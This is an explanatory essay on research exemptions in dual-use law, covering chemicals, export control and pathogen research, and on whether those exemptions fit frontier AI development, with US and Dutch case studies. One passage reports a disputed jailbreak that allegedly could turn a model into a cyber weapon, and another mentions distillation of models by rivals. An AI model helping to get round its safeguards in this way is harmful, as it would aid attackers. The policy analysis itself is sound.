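# Research exemptions in dual-use law and whether they fit frontier AI development

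## What is a research exemption, and what can it depend on?

A research exemption is a rule that frees research on something from legal duties that apply to producing, selling or releasing it. For example, a company must notify the US government before making a new chemical for sale, but not before making a small amount to study it. Laws on weapons exports, dangerous germs and medicines contain similar exemptions. Some apply unconditionally, while others apply only if certain conditions are met. They matter most when a technology is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends.

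Frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, now belong on that list. Their developers train them, test them for dangerous abilities and often use them internally before any customer gets access. Older laws offer several ways to decide how much of this work should count as research.

### What "dual-use" means

The term "dual-use" comes from arms control, and its original sense is narrow. The U.S. Code defines an item as dual-use if it has civilian applications and also applications in warfare, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* contrasts the civil-and-military definition with a broader one in a US policy on pathogen research, which covers any work that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The brief also notes that a 2023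 US executive order, since revoked, applied the label to general-purpose AI models, while the EU AI Act does not use it for models.

The wider sense of "dual-use" suits AI better, because a model can do serious damage without any military involvement. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic used the term this way to describe the cyber abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. The same skill can help defenders repair these flaws or help attackers break in through them.

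### Why lawmakers spare research

The oldest reason for exempting research is that knowledge spreads. A company that sells a product keeps most of the gain, but a finding about how a virus mutates can help every vaccine maker. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) records this argument in the dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Supporters say this work prepares the world for viruses that may arise anyway. Critics reply that it has not led to vaccines or drugs and that safer methods, such as computer modelling, could work as well. The benefit therefore depends on the particular experiment, and calling work "research" does not establish it.

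A second reason is freedom of speech. Scientists work by telling each other things, so a law that restrains them may restrain speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government over its export controls on encryption, arguing that source code is a form of speech. His case was only a partial defeat for the controls, though the forum essay *Restricting dangerous research* treats it as a defeat. Under the current export rules, a printed book of encryption code is not controlled, but the same code on a disk can be. These rules are set out in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls. It is unsettled whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as speech.

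Some risks can be discovered only by testing the technology, so a law that required proof of safety before the first test would require evidence that only the test can supply. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* argues that the social effects of new technology in general are hard to predict, so it may be right to introduce it as an experiment. But this argument applies only if the introduction is run as an experiment, which in the paper's account involves close monitoring, without which nobody learns anything, and conditions under which someone can stop it.

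Finally, lawmakers tend to assume that laboratory work endangers few people, most of them trained. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote this assumption into a chemicals rule (Federal Register, 1986). The rule defined a laboratory as a contained facility that handles relatively small amounts of chemicals in vessels one person can easily manipulate. It excluded pilot plants, where amounts are larger and workers may have less protection. The assumption is sound for many chemicals, but it is weaker for a virus that can spread from person to person, since an accident may harm people who have never been near the building.

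### Three legal forms

Lawyers and journalists use "exemption" loosely for three arrangements with very different consequences. Some research falls outside a law's scope, so the researcher has no duties under that law and doesn't have to tell anyone about the work. Other research is exempt on conditions, and the researcher doesn't have to apply for the exemption but loses it by breaking those conditions. Still other research can go ahead only after an official grants a permit.

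The US Toxic Substances Control Act contains all three. It requires a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before making or importing a new chemical for commercial purposes. According to EPA in the Federal Register, this duty does not cover non-commercial research by universities, government bodies and independent non-profit organisations. Commercial research is exempt if the company makes only small quantities solely for research, warns the people who handle the substance of health risks, and has a technically qualified person supervise. The company files no application, but EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* puts the whole burden of proving eligibility on the company and forbids it to supply the substance to consumers. Test marketing, in which a company sells a limited amount for a limited time to see whether buyers want it, is exempt only by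 permit, and EPA's *Exemptions for Research and Development and Test Marketing* says the company must apply for it.

The form of exemption that applies to a chemist's work can depend on the terms of its funding. If a company gives a university unrestricted funding, EPA regards the research as non-commercial and outside the notice duty. If the company pays under a contract and keeps the patent rights, the research is commercial and the exemption's conditions apply.

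A rule's wording is a poor guide to whether it limits the law's scope or grants a conditional exemption. Under the chemicals rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exemption for research and development* (2024), a company has to warn its workers, keep records for five years and be ready to defend its claim to the exemption. The rule nevertheless opens with "This part does not apply", which sounds like a statement about scope. Under the export rules, by contrast, BIS tells anyone whose item and activity both fall outside the rules that they have no obligations under them and can stop reading.

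The practical difference between a permit, a conditional exemption and an exclusion from scope is when, if ever, the regulator learns of the work. Under a permit, officials learn of it before it begins. Under a conditional exemption, they may learn of it later, from inspecting records or from an accident, and if the work is outside the law's scope, they may never learn of it.

### Seven tests for drawing the line

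Whatever form an exemption takes, it has to turn on some fact about the work. Seven kinds of fact do most of the business.

| Test | What the line depends on | Everyday illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Publication test | Whether the researchers openly publish the results, or mean to | A library lets visitors photograph an old map free if they post the picture for everyone, and charges those who keep it to themselves |
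| Purpose test | What the work is for | A cook may carry a long knife to work; a man on his way to a fight may not |
| Outcome test | What the work may produce | A campsite bans any fire likely to throw sparks, whether the campers want warmth or supper |
| Exposure test | Who may come to harm, how many they are and whether they agreed | A trainee hairdresser may practise on three friends who know she is a trainee, but not on customers off the street |
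| Quantity test | An amount, such as kilograms of a chemical or computing operations used in training | Airline passengers may take small bottles of liquid through security, but not large ones |
| Containment test | Whether the dangerous thing stays inside a controlled facility | A dog may run loose in a fenced garden but needs a lead in the street |
| Market-entry test | Whether someone has sold or supplied the product, or put it into use | A woman may feed her family whatever jam she likes; food-safety rules begin when she sells a jar |

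Real laws combine these criteria. The chemicals exemption limits the amount, requires a research purpose and ends when the substance goes to consumers. It also relaxes one of its duties for work that stays in a laboratory. Still, most regimes have a main criterion. For US export control it is publication, for gain-of-function oversight it is what an experiment may produce, and for drug law it is who is exposed and whether they consented.

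The tests also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. An inspector can check a quantity limit by weighing a drum of chemicals. A purpose test is harder to check because it depends on what someone intends, which may change when a product manager sees the results. An outcome test requires a forecast, which may be wrong even if everyone is honest.

### The life of a frontier model

Developers begin building a model with pre-training. They run an enormous body of text, images or other data through a neural network, and the training program adjusts the strengths of the connections between the network's units so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Those strengths are the weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands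 of specialised chips. The weights exist from the first day, though they are useless at first, and developers save copies of them, called snapshots, during training. At this stage, only the developer's staff and, if the developer rents its computers, perhaps the provider's staff can access the weights.

Further training then makes the raw model useful. Developers show it good examples and reward it for answers that people prefer and for correct solutions in fields such as mathematics and programming. Several sets of weights may exist at this stage. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards, alongside versions trained to behave better. Outsiders may already be interacting with the model too, since Anthropic hires workers through data platforms to compare its models' answers and try to provoke bad ones, which doesn't require access to the weights.

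Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. The developer's own testers do much of this, sometimes on the version without safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. Anthropic also gave outside groups, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview. Testers need to be able to run the model, but they don't need a copy of it.

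*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. At this stage the developer starts to use the model for practical work. The weights do not move, but many more employees can now use them, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. The paper describes internal systems that can read private code, change experimental code and launch new training runs. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before it opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026.

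The next step may be a limited release to chosen outsiders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that a group of large technology and finance companies, and more than 40 other organisations, would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. They reach it through Anthropic's own interface or through cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, which admits only organisations on an allow-list, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The partners can query the model but do not get its weights. This protects the model from copying and tampering, but users can still draw on its abilities, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a foreign adversary may need only that access.

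In a general release, the developer opens the model to the public, either by selling access while keeping the weights or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A developer that keeps the weights can still watch for abuse, change the safeguards or close the service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

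Development and deployment overlap inside AI companies. Anthropic's staff were using early versions of Mythos Preview before the final one existed, and a model may write software for the business and help train its successor on the same day. Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws have inherited from product regulation the idea that development comes before deployment.

### An invented project

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare laws written for very different things. A company trains a frontier model, hoping for a better programming tool. In testing, its staff find that the model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and use them to break in with little human help. The company uses the model internally for six months to write its own software and speed up work on the next model. It then gives 50 partner organisations access so that they can repair their systems. Finally,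 it releases the model to everyone, either by selling access or by publishing the weights.

Much of this has happened. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 50 initial partners for Mythos Preview and added about 150 organisations in June. But Anthropic announced the partner programme only six weeks after wide internal use began, and it said then that it did not plan to make that model generally available. The invented company's longer wait matters because half a year of useful work is harder to describe as a test.

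### Four questions about transfer

A research exemption that works for chemicals or pills may depend on facts specific to them. To think about applying one in a new field, we can use the framework in van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), which treats the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and judges it by the principles that govern experiments on human beings: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be fair. Four narrower questions in the same spirit can show whether an existing exemption would suit frontier AI.

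A research exemption can depend on whether anyone can foresee the danger before the work starts. An official who grants a permit, or a scientist who decides whether an experiment needs review, has to judge by what is known then. In the invented project, the company discovered the model's cyberattack ability only when testing it after training.

A research exemption can depend on whether the people doing the work can contain the danger. Researchers working with a germ have to contain only the germ, but those working with an AI model have to contain both its weights, which a thief could copy, and its actions, which can reach other systems through any network connection it has.

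A research exemption can depend on whether the people at risk know about the risk and agree to it. A volunteer in a drug trial can read a consent form and refuse to sign. For the invented project, the answer depends on who counts as at risk. It might be the employees who work with the model, the 50 partners, or everyone whose bank or hospital runs the flawed software.

To stop the work in time, an outsider must know about it, have the power to halt it, and act while halting it still helps. Kwon and Casper illustrate the first condition with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and see the monitoring data as it comes in. Whether halting still helps depends on the step the company has taken. A regulator can order a company to switch off an internal system or cut off its partners' access, but once the company has published the weights, an order to stop no longer affects the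 copies.

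## How does export control leave open research free?

US export control exempts research when the researchers intend to publish it, even though a finding can't be withdrawn once it is public. This reasoning dates from the Cold War, when American intelligence studies indicated that the Soviet bloc was gathering research from universities and federal laboratories.

### The 1985 directive

In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of whether scientific information needed controls. The panel was led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. It found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that open science at universities was only a minor source of it.

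The Reagan administration built its policy on this finding. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189 or NSDD-189, established that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control, the government has to classify the information. The agency funding the research decides whether classification is needed before it awards the grant or contract, and reviews its awards periodically. The policy leaves almost no room for restricting unclassified research.

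The directive's definition of "fundamental" research includes applied as well as basic research. It depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish such results and share them widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results people ordinarily withhold for commercial or security reasons. The definition does not depend on how dangerous the results are, which matters only when an agency decides whether to classify them.

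NSDD-189 applies to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It allows restrictions that a statute provides for, and export control rests on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned academics who had welcomed the directive that it contained a loophole.

The policy directive is still in force, but federal agencies have not always followed it. *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes complaints that the Defense Department was restricting disclosure of unclassified work more often after the attacks of September 2001. In June 2008 the department told its agencies to stop imposing security limits on access to unclassified fundamental research, and it repeated nearly the same instruction in May 2010 (FAS 2010).

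### The conditions of the exclusion

Because a presidential directive guides agencies rather than exporters, BIS put the principle into section 734.8 of its Export Administration Regulations. Lawyers call this section the fundamental research exclusion. The regulations do not cover technology or software that arises during, or results from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a design or instructions.

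To qualify for the exclusion, research must be in science, engineering or mathematics. It need not be basic, government-funded or done at a university, so a company's research can qualify if the company publishes it.

The exclusion covers a project's results, not its inputs. If an aerospace company lends a university a controlled design for the university's engineers to study, the design stays controlled, even if everything they learn from it is free of controls.

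Researchers are considered to intend to publish if they are free to publish without restriction. They can lose the exclusion during a project, because results become subject to the regulations once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. Restricted results qualify for the exclusion once the restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it.

Finally, the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. This is where sponsors cause trouble. If a sponsor can veto a paper because the results are commercially valuable, the researchers are not free to publish, and the exclusion is gone. Several milder kinds of review before publication do no harm:

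- The sponsor may check that a paper does not reveal confidential information that the sponsor itself supplied.
- Someone may check that publication would not compromise patent rights, as long as this causes only a temporary delay.
- Scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research centre may go through their employer's own clearance system.
- Researchers may volunteer a paper for government review, provided that they release it in line with the outcome.

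A university can also lose the exclusion by accepting limits on foreign participation. If a company sponsors a project on condition that, for security reasons, no Chinese citizens work on it, the university has accepted a national security restriction. BIS is a little more lenient with government-funded research. It treats bans on foreign participants, limits on showing drafts to foreigners, and a government right to forbid publication as specific national security controls. Results from a project with such controls can still qualify, but only if the team has satisfied every control and is free to publish. A general reminder in the contract that export laws exist is not such a control.

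A project's legal status can therefore change because of one clause that a university's contracts office accepts, although nothing has changed in the laboratory.

### Publishing, showing and shipping

A separate rule, section 734.7, covers material that is already public, regardless of who produced it or why. Technology or software counts as published when anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. The rule also lets an author send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal editors or referees if she intends it to become public on acceptance.

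Some material stays controlled after publication, including encryption software that doesn't meet extra criteria and computer files that are ready to direct a machine to make a gun or its frame. A person who downloads one of these gun files can use it with little understanding of how it works.

Under section 734.13, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the rules treat as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who has since become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The release can happen through a conversation, an e-mail or letting the person look at a machine, if that reveals how the controlled technology works. The research exclusion is valuable to universities mainly because it covers such releases. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental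 Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that it permits collaboration even with nationals of countries of concern, as long as the researchers meet its conditions.

The deemed export rule applies to source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, but not to object code, the translated version that a computer runs. A foreign employee in Boston may therefore run a controlled program without a licence, even if her employer would need one to show her the source code. Sending the same object code abroad is an ordinary export.

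The exclusions for research and published material cover only information and software. Equipment, materials and other items in the United States generally remain subject to the regulations, and whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. A biologist can publish the method for growing a dangerous microbe and still need a licence to send a sample of it, or a large fermenter, to a colleague overseas.

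### One algorithm in two places

Suppose a university group and a company in the same American city independently invent the same algorithm for picking a faint radar echo out of noise. Suppose also that the export rules require a licence to send such technology, or the equipment that runs it, to China. The university group has a grant without restrictions and will publish the method and the code, while the company will keep both secret.

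| Event | University group | Company |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen on the staff reads the source code | No licence | Deemed export to China, so a licence |
| She runs the object code on an office computer | No licence | No licence |
| A colleague e-mails the method to an engineer in Beijing | No licence | Export, so a licence |
| Someone ships a radar receiver built for the algorithm to Beijing | Licence | Licence |

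Either group can change its legal position without changing the algorithm or what a hostile air force could do with it. If the company posts its code on a public website, it can discuss the code with anyone. If the university group signs a new contract that lets a sponsor block publication, its Chinese student needs a licence to see new results. If the professor publishes the paper but holds back the code to start a business, the paper is free of controls, but the code becomes controlled when she decides to keep it.

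### The arms rules and John Reece Roth

The State Department controls weapons and military data under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These rules also exempt fundamental research, but more narrowly, because the work must take place at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States. Research loses the exemption if the researchers accept limits on publication, or if the government funds it and places specific controls on access to the results.

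John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for violating the US arms export law. In May 2004 the US Air Force gave a contract to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Roth held a minority stake, to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011), he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the project's second phase was subject to export controls, and the contract terms barred foreign nationals from working on it.

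Roth nevertheless brought in Xin Dai, a Chinese graduate student. At first an American student handled the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it, but Dai eventually gained access to the weekly reports. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to test equipment built for the project. When Roth proposed that Nourgostar take over from Dai, the university's export control officer looked into the work. Roth told her the work was military but its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad.

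On 16 May 2006 Roth flew to China to lecture, carrying a printed weekly report and files on a flash drive and a laptop. Nobody opened the files there, but he had Dai e-mail him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of one count of conspiracy, fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one count of wire fraud. He was sentenced to 48 months in prison followed by two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

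On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not yet military because the next tests would have used a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument on 5 January 2011 and held that the controls applied at every stage of a project whose final aim was a military drone. It also held that the government had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the items were on the official munitions list. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 3 October 2011, as JD Supra reported.

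Roth's project fell outside the protection for open research because a military contract restricted access to it. He knew about the restrictions, and several people had pointed them out to him. He had published in the same field without trouble. The case is therefore narrower than it sounds when people tell it, as they sometimes do, as a warning to any professor with foreign students.

### The European exemption and Ron Fouchier

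European Union export rules exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Regulation 2021/821, in force since 2021, kept both exemptions from its 2009 predecessor. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, quotes the definition of basic research as work done principally to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". This tests the purpose of the research, so applied research fails even if the researchers intend to publish every detail, although in that case it would pass under the American rule.

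The difference became important in 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work, and the American journal Science was to publish it. A US advisory board on biosecurity first recommended leaving out details of the method. In March 2012 it supported publication of a revised manuscript, with a third of its members opposed.

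The Dutch government then required an export licence before Fouchier could send the manuscript to Science. Ministers explained to parliament on 19 April, in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that the manuscript contained detailed information on producing a microbe on the EU control list, and that sending such information out of the EU required a licence, just as sending the microbe did. The maximum penalty for exporting without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. No one in Europe had previously needed an export licence to submit a paper to an international journal.

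Fouchier applied for the export licence under protest. On 23 April, thirty experts met in The Hague to discuss the risks and benefits, though the Dutch government did not intend the meeting to produce a recommendation. The government granted the licence four days later, and Science published the paper in June. Erasmus still went to court to establish that Fouchier should not have needed a licence.

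On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges held that exemptions from non-proliferation rules should be read narrowly. They decided that the findings were not in the public domain because the study went beyond known methods, and they took the journal *Science*'s interest as a sign of its novelty. On that reasoning, the public-domain exemption will rarely help a scientist with something new to publish. The judges also held that the work was not basic research because making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

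The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling in 2015. Enemark dates the judgment to 18 June, and Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) dates it to 15 July. The judges reasoned that Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage and had no case. They did not decide whether his research was basic or applied, or whether he had needed a licence at all. The Dutch government believed that its export control system remained in place. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed the same, and that anyone wanting to test the point would have to sue before applying for a licence.

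Van der Bruggen also noticed that Fouchier defended the work in court as fundamental research but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines against it. Scientists who apply for grants have good reason to promise practical benefits, but under a purpose test those promises can weaken a claim that the work is fundamental research.

The export rules also had odd results. Fouchier pointed out that the ruling would not affect his plans for H7N9, another bird flu virus that had killed 43 people that year, because the virus was not on the control list. Van der Bruggen thought that a Dutch scientist publishing in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although the article might spread worldwide within minutes.

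### Is openness a good enough reason?

The main criticism of the American exclusion is that it favours openness however dangerous the results may be. A scientist who finds a way to make a virus more contagious needs no export licence if she intends to publish the method. If, as a precaution, she shares it with only twenty vaccine researchers, the exclusion no longer applies because she has restricted her results, and she may need a licence to send them to the foreigners in the group.

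Enemark objects that the European rules let a government only allow full publication or forbid it, even when experts disagree about which is worse. He proposes a permit for "targeted export". The scientist would name the individuals who should receive the findings, and the government would authorise sending them only to those people. Governments belonging to the Biological Weapons Convention would also receive the findings, so that nobody could mistake the restricted sharing for a secret weapons programme. Part of the burden would fall on the scientists, whose careers depend on publication.

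Defenders of the exclusion reply that secrecy harms science more than it prevents harm elsewhere. Other researchers cannot check or repeat an experiment without the method. Influenza research also depends on virus samples from developing countries, which may stop sharing them if laboratories in rich countries hide what they learn. Published recipes may also help attackers less than people fear. Enemark cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that success in weapons work depends heavily on organisation and management, which are hard to pass on. But he argues that a good paper gathers scattered knowledge and explains it clearly, so it can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs, even when each piece was already public.

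The defenders also argue that classification remains available for truly dangerous work. This is convincing for a weapons project, where the agency knows what it is funding, but less so for a discovery like Fouchier's. Under NSDD-189 the funding agency first decides whether to classify research before the award, and van der Bruggen reports that the result surprised Fouchier's team. Later reviews could catch such a result, but only if officials learned of it before the scientists made it public, and Fouchier had announced his at a conference. The directive also does not address research without federal funding.

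Pressure on the exclusion in Washington has more to do with foreign partners, especially Chinese ones, than with dangerous findings. Mayer Brown describes a series of measures since 2021 that attach conditions to research funding without changing the exclusion's wording. The Association of American Universities (AAU) lists one from the 2025 defence act, which bars Defense Department funding to universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions.

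On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would bar the use of federal grants for collaboration with a wide range of countries unless a law or a political appointee allowed it (Zhang 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*). The advocacy group Stand Up for Science objected that a grant with such limits would disqualify the research from the export-control exclusion. If that is right, scientists who complied with the funding rule could also need export licences for work they still intended to publish.

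## What happens when export control is applied to frontier models?

BIS framed its research exclusion around papers, designs and source code. The US government has since applied export control to frontier models twice. In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the most advanced models on its control list, in a rule it never enforced. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, and within hours the company switched off two models for every customer worldwide.

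### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was published on 15 January, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, unless the developer had published them. The bureau used the number of operations as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

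A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS made an exception for recipients based in 18 friendly places, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they kept the weights secure. It would normally have refused a licence for recipients based elsewhere. Its reason was that weights are easy to copy. A terrorist group that obtained them once might keep the model's full abilities for good, and nobody could easily stop further copies.

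BIS left out published weights because of how it assessed the models of the day. It knew of no published model trained with 10^26 operations, and it judged the best published models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". It also left out closed models weaker than the best published one, because an adversary could download the published model instead. The control would therefore have stopped applying to more closed models as stronger models were published, in any country.

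On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Two accounts that describe the rule as rescinded are therefore not quite right. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025.

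ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, remained in the regulations but was not enforced until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept some of the provisions on chips but removed that entry.

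### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. "Foreign person" here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it disabled both models for everyone.

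Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately impose an immediate licence requirement on a single company, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said the jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, that other public models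 could also find. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source account that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter did not address Fable 5. On a literal reading, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could now work with Mythos 5, which was reserved for selected organisations, but not with Fable 5, which the public had been using.

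Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that both models would return to their respective users, although S&P Global (2026) later called the change a partial reversal. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), Fable came back with new safeguards that pass requests to a weaker model more often.

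At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the decision had rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Londoño, who opposes official approval of AI models in general, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. He considers it worse in some ways than an open licensing system because developers have no public standard for what would make a model too dangerous to release.

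### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the June order. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Neither Section 744.22 nor the Act fits the order comfortably. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order applied to Canadians and Russians alike. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that they believe the Act requires. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters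 do not need the sign-off that licences do. This testimony addressed BIS procedure but not the members' question about the statute.

A harder question for the government is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the deemed export rule, dealing with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it releases technology or source code. Fable's users send prompts and receive replies, while the weights and code stay on the servers. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Even the AI Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on people who used a model through an app or API.

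The Harvard Law Review expects the government to cite distillation in reply. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, gaining abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The reply has some force because export control exists to stop useful knowledge from crossing borders, and distillation carries some of it across.

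But export law already tolerates a leak similar to distillation. Programmers can, with difficulty, work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. This comparison applies only to users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. However, a foreign customer of Fable doesn't receive the object code either. Distillation also requires many queries, so it is a better argument for limiting mass querying than for stopping a Canadian office worker from asking one question.

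Rozenshtein raises another theory, that the export is the model's answer to a user. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build software for cyberattacks might qualify. This theory avoids the difficulty about "release" because the user clearly receives the answer. But Commerce imposed the requirement on the models themselves and named no controlled item that they would help to make.

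The Harvard Law Review also suggests Anthropic could argue that the models were already so widely available that the exclusion for published software applied. This defence is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if customers receive only answers, Anthropic has neither released the software to them nor published it.

### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it would also seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argues that the order exceeds what the Export Control Reform Act allows and that the models are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from control.

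The court has issued no reported ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, so the government can argue that nothing remains to decide. Fouchier's appeal in Amsterdam also ended without a ruling on the underlying export-control dispute.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the question by giving BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and Mayer Brown described it as still pending at the end of June. It lapses if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

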